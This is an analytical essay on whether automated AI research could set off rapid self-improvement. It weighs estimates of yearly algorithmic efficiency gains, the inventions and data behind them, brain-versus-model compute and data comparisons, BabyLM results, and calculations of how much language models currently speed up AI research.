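The estimate of six years for a thousandfold improvement assumed that efficiency triples every year. That rate comes from the history of language models, and how well it predicts future gains depends on where the past gains came from. If they came from a long series of small discoveries, many automated researchers could make such discoveries faster, and a new architecture would probably need a long series of its own before it worked well. If most of the gains came from a few large steps, along with bigger training runs and better data, extra researchers without extra chips would achieve less than the trend suggests, and a new architecture might come close to its best performance soon after its invention.

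The size of the gains matters too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated AI research with fixed amounts of computing power and human labour. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of all runs, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. No other factor in the model had nearly as large an effect.

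### Estimates of the yearly gain

The standard figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, but it cites a single 2024 study, so it adds little independent support.

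Ho has since criticized the figure, writing in an essay for the research group Epoch AI that his model wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

Later estimates are higher. They judge models by benchmark scores, which also reflect better data and some of the training done after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score and estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score fell. Its main method gave a sixfold gain per year, and two others gave tenfold and twentyfold gains. Because there are so few data points, some comparisons produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth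 of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-millionfold gain in a year.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis for MIRI, Scher (2025) measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of twelve score levels, he identified the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute, and drew a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

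| What became cheaper | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text equally well, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| Reaching a given benchmark score, mostly through pretraining | 6-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| Reaching a given capability, all training included (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| Matching an existing capability (Scher's forecast for the following year) | 20-fold | 2- to 200-fold |

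Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's method was unreliable because the results for individual score levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. He also thought newer models might score higher partly because developers had trained them with the tests in mind. But he agreed that threefold a year is too low for catching up.

Catching up is easier partly because of *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 units of compute to reach a new level of ability, and a year later a rival uses 50 to distil an equally able model from it. The compute needed for that ability has fallen 20-fold, but the rival could not have reached it first with 50 units. A laboratory trying to build the best model has no better model to distil from. The catch-up rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast language models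 could improve their successors, although it matters a lot for how soon others can copy them.

### Looking for the inventions behind the gains

From 2012 to 2023, the threefold rate amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions that produced it.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer, put back older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to predict text equally well. A newer way of representing word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) by 1.67, and a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network stable by almost 1.9. Changes to the learning-rate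 schedule, which controls how large the adjustments are during training, made less than 5 per cent difference.

These gains don't simply multiply. The separate gains from four changes made since 2017 implied a combined gain of about 3.6-fold, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.3-fold. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might work much worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

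Everything they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold at small scale. They then allowed for three things they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. That brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

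Training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes revealed most of the missing gain. The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold across the range tested. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, it reached 352-fold.

The benefit of a second change grew with scale. Developers have to divide their compute between making the network bigger and training it on more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for this that recommended too little text for large models. In 2022, the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model corrected the rule. At 2023 compute budgets, the correction raised efficiency about 3.7-fold, while all the changes whose benefit did not grow with scale together raised it only 2.6-fold.

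Multiplying the three figures gives a total of about 3,360-fold, still a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction supplied more than ten of the nearly twelve doublings in that total, or 88 per cent.

The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated far beyond the LSTM experiments, which used less than a hundred-thousandth of a 2023 training budget. Gundlach and colleagues show that a 25 per cent change in the difference between the two scaling exponents, which describe how fast each design improves with compute, could put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The same two changes account for most of the gain across that range, so their large share is better supported than the total. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

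### When an old invention looks like new progress

An invention is *scale-dependent* if its advantage changes with the amount of compute. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one in a small training run, and this advantage doubles whenever compute grows 10 times. A company adopts the method in the first year, then makes its training runs 10 times larger every year and invents nothing else.

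| Year | Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Advantage over the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 20-fold |
| 3 | 100 | 4,000 | 40-fold |
| 4 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 80-fold |

The efficiency of the company's models doubles every year when measured against the old method, but shows no progress when measured against the method of the first year. If the company had kept its compute at 1, the advantage would have stayed at 10-fold.

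Gundlach and colleagues work out a realistic case in which a series of growing transformers with mixture of experts gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. The same series is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its growth rate relative to them is zero. The effects of better methods and scale are hard to separate in Ho's original data because later models have mostly been larger, though the data include models of different sizes from the same years, which makes separating them possible in principle.

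Past efficiency gains seem to have depended heavily on growth in compute, which matters for any acceleration that has to happen on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses earlier figures from the MIT group to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without that growth. With the growth in compute that actually took place, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at a small fixed amount, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the transformer.

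Scale dependence suggests that automated researchers without more chips would make slower progress than the historical trend, but Forethought thinks it can also support the opposite view. If each increase in compute makes a new set of inventions worthwhile, the gains available at one scale may be weak evidence about those available at another. If an acceleration started with far more compute than laboratories have today, researchers might have many good ideas to draw on that would not have been useful before. Large training runs also make good ideas easier to recognise, since even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

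Measurements support the first argument, and the second is mainly a reason to distrust those measurements. But Cunningham and colleagues think laboratories may have found methods suited to large runs only because their runs kept growing. If so, the 155-fold figure may understate what they could have found with fixed compute.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives reasons both to raise and to lower earlier estimates of whether software could sustain an acceleration. Those estimates assumed a threefold yearly efficiency gain. If the true gain is tenfold, software has grown about twice as fast in logarithmic terms, and the estimated return on research effort roughly doubles. But the estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Ho now thinks a software explosion is less likely than he did before, and gives about a 15 per cent chance that software could improve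 100,000-fold within a year of AI research being automated.

### The case for data

Scale-dependent inventions don't explain recent progress very well. Ho notes that models had become much more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

Better training data may also explain much of the earlier progress, as Millidge claims. In Epoch AI's summary of his argument, developers once trained models on raw web pages and now use carefully processed, often artificial text aimed at the tasks they want the models to do. Developers pay a great deal for such data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. Microsoft has taken this approach far, training its small Phi models largely on artificial text. However, a gain from text written by a larger model is partly a catch-up gain, because somebody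 had to train the larger model first.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They took the published model designs and the public data sets of different years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. (The gains overlapped here as well. Replacing both the design and the data gave about a 15-fold gain, compared with the 44-fold that multiplication would suggest.)

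The experiment probably exaggerates the importance of data for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it learns more if its developers remove the worst text, but a large one can absorb almost everything and may perform worse if they remove too much. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to model design made very large training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory. A comparison of small models doesn't measure this benefit.

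If progress came mainly from data, it isn't clear whether automated researchers would speed it up. Most of the data sets in the experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and selecting better from a fixed collection can't keep producing gains forever. However, Greenblatt told Patel and Han that much of the past work on data consisted of trying different selections and seeing which produced the best model, which AI systems could do themselves. Other data, such as the practice tasks described earlier, still depends on human experts to write it.

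### Byrnes's categories and the nanochat check

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes draws on the work of Gundlach and colleagues and sorts the improvements into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Better network designs and optimizers | Probably less than 10-fold since 2018, leaving out the transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
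| Longer context | Methods that let a model take in more text at once | Probably very important, but he can't put a number on it |
| Optimizations | Code that makes better use of particular chips | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a firm ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, text produced by other models | Important, size unknown |
| Changes that aren't really about efficiency | Reinforcement learning, reasoning before answering, images | Important, but separate from the usual yearly figures |

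Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year. Byrnes thinks some estimates like this count the same progress twice. He imagines a company that uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40 per cent because the chips now spend longer communicating. Its engineers then get back to 60 per cent. They may record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but the company is using each chip only as well as before, so anyone who has already counted the new chips has counted the whole improvement. A commenter's figures support him, showing that the share of capacity used in large published training runs from 2019 to 2025 varied by less than a factor of two.

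As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Karpathy's small open project for training language models. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on 32 chips over seven days for about $43,000. Nanochat scored slightly higher on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training, which cost about $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

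Byrnes suggests that the fall could break down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (better data) = 600

Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or a little under twofold a year. The learning algorithms alone account for a gain of about 26 per cent a year. This split is a guess that Byrnes says he didn't check in detail. It shows that his account can fit the total, but other splits would too. He had some reason to give data the largest share, because the tests cover knowledge and reasoning, and nanochat learns from selected educational text, while GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to.

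Several commenters thought Byrnes had left out too much. One said that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because a smaller model that has had it can match a larger one that hasn't. They also questioned the line between algorithms and data, because AlphaGo Zero produced all its own training games, so its better data came from its better algorithm. Byrnes answered that Ho's threefold and Amodei's fourfold figures don't include reinforcement learning, and that he hadn't meant to belittle it.

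He may be right about those two figures, but the commenter's way of counting is more useful for judging self-improvement, which depends on how capable a model a laboratory can get from the same compute. Ho's survey for Epoch AI includes one estimate that the gain from early reasoning models was about tenfold on science and mathematics tests. These models use more compute to answer each question, so some of the compute saved in training is spent when the models are used.

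Another commenter listed more than a dozen recent inventions from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. One of the MIT researchers replied that their study stopped in 2023 and that they considered many of the later inventions important. Companies also keep some methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines how much smaller a model can be and still reach a given score, and attributes about as much of the reduction to individual companies' private know-how as to shared progress. A history based on published inventions will miss many small, private discoveries.

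There is fairly good evidence that pretraining gains up to 2023 came largely from a few large steps that helped more as training runs grew, and that data also contributed a lot. We therefore can't assume that automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could start from a threefold yearly gain and speed it up. The evidence is much thinner for the period since 2023, when reinforcement learning became important. Practice tasks and ways of learning from them may offer automated researchers more room for improvement than network designs have.

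### What carries over to another architecture

To apply this history to a new architecture, Byrnes describes two views. One is that people working on a machine-learning method soon come close to the best results their data and hardware allow, and the other is that there are many improvements to find, which will take thousands of person-years and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. He thinks language models fit the first view better, and that a new architecture would therefore need little refinement.

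Byrnes loosely associates the first school with Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff. In 2018, Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly have matched the AI of 2017 within three years, if they had been given 2017's hardware, data and other software. That is 60 person-years, fairly close to the 30 that Byrnes allows for the last stretch to superintelligence.

Researchers may have improved the core algorithm so little since 2018 because the transformer was already close to the best design of its kind, or because much better designs exist but are hard to find. We can't tell which explanation is correct by adding up past gains, but Byrnes's argument depends on the first. If the second is right, a new architecture that starts out inefficient could stay that way for a long time. At Byrnes's upper estimate of 30 per cent a year for the core algorithm, a thousandfold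 improvement would take about 26 years.

Image recognition fits the first school less well. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, fell 44-fold in seven years. Byrnes says that work on image recognition might lead to a different conclusion, but that he hadn't looked into it.

Developers followed a mistaken scaling rule for two years before Chinchilla corrected it. Byrnes thinks the mistake lasted partly because it did little harm until models became very large, and partly because finding it took a series of very expensive training runs. Researchers could find such mistakes in days if a brain-like AI needs as little compute as he expects, but they could again be slow to find them if it needs a data centre. Gundlach and colleagues warn that learning to scale another architecture properly might take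 as much work as it took for transformers.

They also suggest that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A small group with little compute could then have the right algorithm and abandon it because its first results were poor. That would help explain how a powerful architecture could go unnoticed for years, as Byrnes expects. Somebody would also have to take an expensive risk on the architecture before it could improve quickly.

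## How efficiently brains and language models learn

That risk would be small if the right architecture needed as little computation as the brain seems to. Estimating from the brain how much AI could still improve requires knowing how much computation a brain does and how much experience it learns from, and both are hard to measure.

### How much the brain computes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many operations per second would be enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. An operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind a chip performs, but Carlsmith doesn't assume that the brain itself does arithmetic. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

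The method he trusts most estimates how much computation it would take to imitate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. Neurons pass signals to each other across connections called synapses. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses that each carry about one signal a second, and a computer needs ten operations to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Other plausible values give totals from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

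A second method takes a part of the brain whose job existing programs can roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computation those programs use to get an estimate for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does.

The third method uses energy. Physics sets a minimum cost for erasing one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, and if every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more operations than that. (The fourth method looks at how much information the brain moves around, but Carlsmith hadn't vetted those estimates.)

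He concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations by the age of twenty (about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds). Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 800 times as many.

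| Brain's operations per second | Total over 20 years | Grok 4's training compared with that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 80,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 800 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 8 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ | less than a thousandth as much |

If efficiency tripled every year, language models would close an 800-fold gap in about six years and an 8-fold gap in less than two. So even within the range Carlsmith finds most plausible, the brain could be evidence that either an enormous improvement or a fairly ordinary one is possible.

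A computer fast enough to run a mind is not necessarily fast enough to train one. Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to run a brain, and training an artificial network usually takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition program he mentions uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A brain learns while it runs, so the computation it does over a lifetime includes its training, but a computer could train a mind with that much computation only if its learning algorithm were as good as the brain's.

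### Whether the brain's efficiency carries over to chips

Computers also have to store information and move it around, which Carlsmith's figures leave out. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, thinks this matters a great deal. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, each involving at least a memory read, a small calculation and a memory write. Only a small share of synapses is active at any moment, but graphics chips work best when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, including those that don't affect the result. He therefore thinks a chip would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second to do the same work.

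By his figures, a high-end chip of the time could do 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten would match the brain's arithmetic speed. But the chip could do only about 10¹² memory operations a second and held 100 gigabytes, compared with about 10 terabytes for the brain. Matching the brain on either memory speed or capacity would take about 100 chips. Byrnes's guess that one gaming card would be enough therefore depends on the brain's algorithm needing far less memory than the number of synapses suggests.

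Cannell estimates that 32 years of human learning would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations on graphics chips. Grok 4's training took 5 to 500 times as many.

Cannell uses the brain's efficiency, including its energy efficiency, to argue against a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky had written that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires. At 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, the brain uses 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, and a millionfold improvement would reduce this to 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Cannell thinks this is too little for ordinary circuits to do the same work reliably. Circuits that avoid erasing information could in theory use less, but he expects them to be much bigger, slower or more prone to errors.

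The energy argument limits how far hardware might surpass the brain, but it has little bearing on how quickly someone could find a better way to train models on existing chips. On that question, Cannell argues from evolution. Neural circuits have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and distantly related animals have ended up with similar designs. He argues that researchers have since rediscovered the same general solution, so there probably isn't a radically better one to find.

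This is a decent reason to doubt that software will suddenly become thousands of times more efficient than the brain, but a much weaker reason to doubt that language models could become as efficient as the brain. Cannell himself wrote in 2023 that the largest models had used about as much computation as a human lifetime, and orders of magnitude more data, but had captured only some of human intelligence. If so, the brain was still learning more efficiently, and a new architecture that copied how it does this could make a large gain without becoming more efficient than the brain.

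One commenter objected that even the brain can't be near its limit, since Einstein did far more for science than an average person without using noticeably more computing power. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates such differences. About 100 billion people have lived, so if the brain's design allowed someone ten times as able as von Neumann, Cannell would expect a few to have existed. Another commenter raised the gap between people and chimpanzees. Cannell thinks human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat larger and trained for longer. He attributes the rest of the difference to culture passed on through language, which AI already inherits from us.

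Cannell's history of human genius covers only what evolution could build out of cells. Byrnes expects AI systems to copy what other systems have learned directly into their own weights, and no brain has ever done the equivalent with its synapses. Cannell also accepts that a sudden takeoff would be more plausible if the total computation needed to match the brain were near the bottom of his range. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, over twenty years, gives a total slightly below that range.

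### Words, games and other experience

The gap in data looks even larger. Children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). At that rate, a person would hear 200 million words by the age of twenty. Developers typically train language models on trillions of words, and each trillion is 5,000 times what the twenty-year-old has heard. Reading narrows the gap only a little, since two hours a day at 250 words a minute adds about 11 million words a year.

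Programs that learn without human text need a lot of experience too. One version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

The comparison of words leaves out what children take in through their senses. If the eyes of a child who is awake for twelve hours a day sent the brain a million bytes a second, they would send about 8 × 10¹³ bytes by the age of five. That is slightly more than the text of ten trillion words, so counting it would close the data gap. But most of this data is highly repetitive, and people blind from birth still learn to speak and reason, so vision probably doesn't explain much of the difference in learning language. It may explain more of the difference in understanding how objects behave. Counting the senses doesn't affect the comparison of compute, because the estimates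 for the brain already include the work of seeing and hearing.

A fairer objection, which applies to both compute and data, is that a language model learns much more than any one person. It can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, and much of its training goes into facts that a twenty-year-old has never come across. Nobody knows how much training a model would need to match just one person's knowledge and skills. It would presumably be less than Grok 4 had, so the 800-fold figure probably overstates the difference in learning ability.

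Evolution may also have done some of the brain's training. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on neuroscience and AI, describes biological learning as running on many time scales, from seconds for getting used to a sensation to millennia for evolution. Language models have only two, training and use. If evolution did much of the brain's training before birth, a fair comparison would count evolution's data and compute in the brain's total.

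The size of the genome limits what that share could be. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold about 750 megabytes. Cannell's estimate for the contents of an adult brain is roughly 13,000 times as large, so the genome can't contain the strengths of most synapses. It has room for a learning algorithm, some built-in drives and a rough wiring plan.

But evolution may have gone through an astronomical number of brains before it reached this design, and researchers might face a long search for it too. They would only have to find it once, though, and every later training run could be as efficient as a child's learning. The evolution objection is therefore a better argument that a brain-like architecture will be hard to discover than that it will be inefficient to train.

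### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests part of the data gap by having teams train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

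The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 per cent, and their pooled answers reach 96. GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden from the middle of a passage. A GPT-2 model, trained only to predict the next word, scored 75 per cent after training on 100 million words.

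These scores make the models look somewhat more efficient than they are. GPT-BERT's text included educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, and only about a fifth of it was transcribed speech. The models also read their text several times, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers defended this by arguing that people can learn again from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that they gave no evidence. The idea is plausible, since the brain consolidates memories during sleep, but nobody has shown that revisiting memories is equivalent to hearing everything ten times.

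The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still learn. To turn "the boy who is tall can swim" into a question, a child moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes first. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children tend to follow word order instead of sentence structure. In another test of such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words got 65 per cent right. On forming questions, it did barely better than guessing, even when trained on five times as much text.

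The models' shortfall doesn't seem to come from the kind of text they were trained on. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Putting easy sentences before hard ones hasn't reliably helped either. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways. They add that this doesn't prove children are born with rules of grammar, since a better general-purpose learner might learn grammar without them.

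*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round, the first to limit repetition. Models in the smaller track could train on 100 million words in total, counting repeats, and those in the larger track on a billion. In the smaller track, the winner on language tasks averaged 58.3, one point above the organisers' best baseline. In the larger track, the winner averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by a version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design. Only four teams entered that track, so the lack of progress is weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could do.

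Some of the 2025 models did about as well on BLiMP as Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama, which was trained on far more text. Llama evidently learned something other than basic grammar from most of that extra text. On tests of language understanding, all the small models still scored below both people and Llama.

Unlike large models, the small models also could not learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after a model had trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or pieces of words. That is more than ten times the number of words a person hears by age twenty, and people can learn from a few examples long before then.

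*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the challenge limits the number of words and passes but not the number of calculations. A team could in principle make up for scarce data with more computing power, which would narrow the gap in data but widen the gap in computation. In the 2025 text-only tracks, however, models that used more compute didn't score noticeably higher. The best results came from changes to the network's design or its training task, which mildly supports the view that a better learning algorithm exists.

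By September 2026, a model built by an AI system had the top score on the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system at Zhejiang University, read the literature, designed training methods and ran the experiments. Its first model averaged 42.02 across nine measures and its second averaged 42.25, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else.

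The improved method is meant to stop a model from relying on nearby clues. If a passage says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can often guess a missing word from its neighbours without keeping track of the key. The Qiushi team's system therefore hid more of the neighbouring words, which made the model look further back. The gain was small, and the team is reporting on its own system. The leading models were also far from a child's understanding of the world. On a test of everyday physical judgment, the ten entries that Yang and colleagues list scored between 36 and 41 per cent, while guessing would score 37.5. Children learn such things largely by handling objects, so the models' lack of senses may well matter here.

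### Learning without forgetting, and other architectures

A model that learned from few examples would still need somewhere to store what it learned. Fellous and colleagues write that attempts to add continual learning to language models have damaged what the models learned in their original training. Many skills depend on the same weights, so adjusting those weights for a new skill disturbs the others.

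*LIFE*, a proposal from Nokia Bell Labs (Lee and Hosangadi, 2026), sorts the remedies into a few families. Developers can restrict changes to the weights that older skills depend on, mix old examples in with the new ones, or set aside separate weights for each new task. In its table of twelve kinds of method, only one fully qualifies as learning in real time, and that one improves the notes and instructions a model receives without changing its weights. The ratings are Lee and Hosangadi's own judgment, and they use that method in their design. If they are right, the most practical form of continual learning in early 2026 was still to improve a model's notes, which is open to Byrnes's objection that notes are useless to a reader who lacks the concepts.

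They also review designs that imitate particular features of the brain. Networks whose neurons communicate in brief spikes can use very little energy on special chips, but they are hard to train and lose accuracy when small. "Liquid" networks, whose internal state keeps shifting as signals arrive, adapt well but train slowly and have trouble with large data sets. Using little energy does not mean a network learns quickly, and neither design has come close to replacing the transformer.

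Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has proposed an architecture called OaK (short for "Options and Knowledge") that would begin with no built-in knowledge and learn continually by acting in its surroundings, without a fixed set of training data. According to Lee and Hosangadi, no one has fully implemented it. Some of its algorithms exist separately, and Sutton asked other researchers to help build the rest in a talk at a major AI conference in late 2025.

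Several well-known researchers have started companies with related aims. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which aims to build AI that learns how the physical world works. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns from its own experience. The founders' records are a good reason to take these companies seriously, but the companies' aims are not evidence that their systems will learn from less data or computation than language models do.

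## How much language models now speed up AI research

The new companies have yet to show that their ideas work, while language models already do much of the daily work of AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues examined whether this help is enough to make progress accelerate by itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. They calculated that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent per point, and they think it is rising.

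Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

### Where the 15 per cent comes from

The calculation rearranges the growth condition into three factors, whose product has to exceed 1:

(% gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort) × (% gain in research effort from one more index point) × (index points from a 1% gain in efficiency)

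The first factor is the return to research, r. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort has also tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1.

The third factor comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher on the index, so 1 per cent more compute corresponds to about 0.065 of a point. Assuming that a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as more compute, raising the index by one point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, which requires about 15 per cent more research effort when r is 1. If each new point increases research effort by more than that, the next point arrives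 sooner than the last.

They had almost no direct evidence for the second factor, so they made a rough check. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with the coding agent Claude Code, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known experiment that year found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4).

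The result depends heavily on the first factor. The table shows the threshold under other estimates of how fast efficiency grows, with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Source of the estimate | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, the largest training runs | 0.83 | 18% |
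| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues, all training included | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | Ho, 2026, all training included | 2.10 | 7% |

If Ho's tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress is right, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough for AI to accelerate itself. The conclusion that it isn't yet doing so therefore depends partly on using an older, lower estimate.

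However, the 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they point out that human labour is only one input to research. If staff account for a third of research spending, and each 1 per cent gain in their output raises total research effort by a third of 1 per cent, then a fourfold gain in their output raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point.

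An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the fourfold figure were right, but research had become only 1.4 times as productive over the first ten points, each of the last six would have raised productivity by about 19 per cent. That is above the 15 per cent threshold, although the average is below it. Nobody has published figures that would show whether this happened.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest also estimating the second factor from what laboratories spend. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computation implies that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the model. The gain in total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even at 30 per cent, that share would have to be at least half for the gain to reach 15 per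 cent per point.

No laboratory publishes the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding, but it seems to be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it would now be 10 per cent. This growth also complicates the first factor, because research effort that includes the models' work may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Unless efficiency is also improving faster, r would then be lower than 1.

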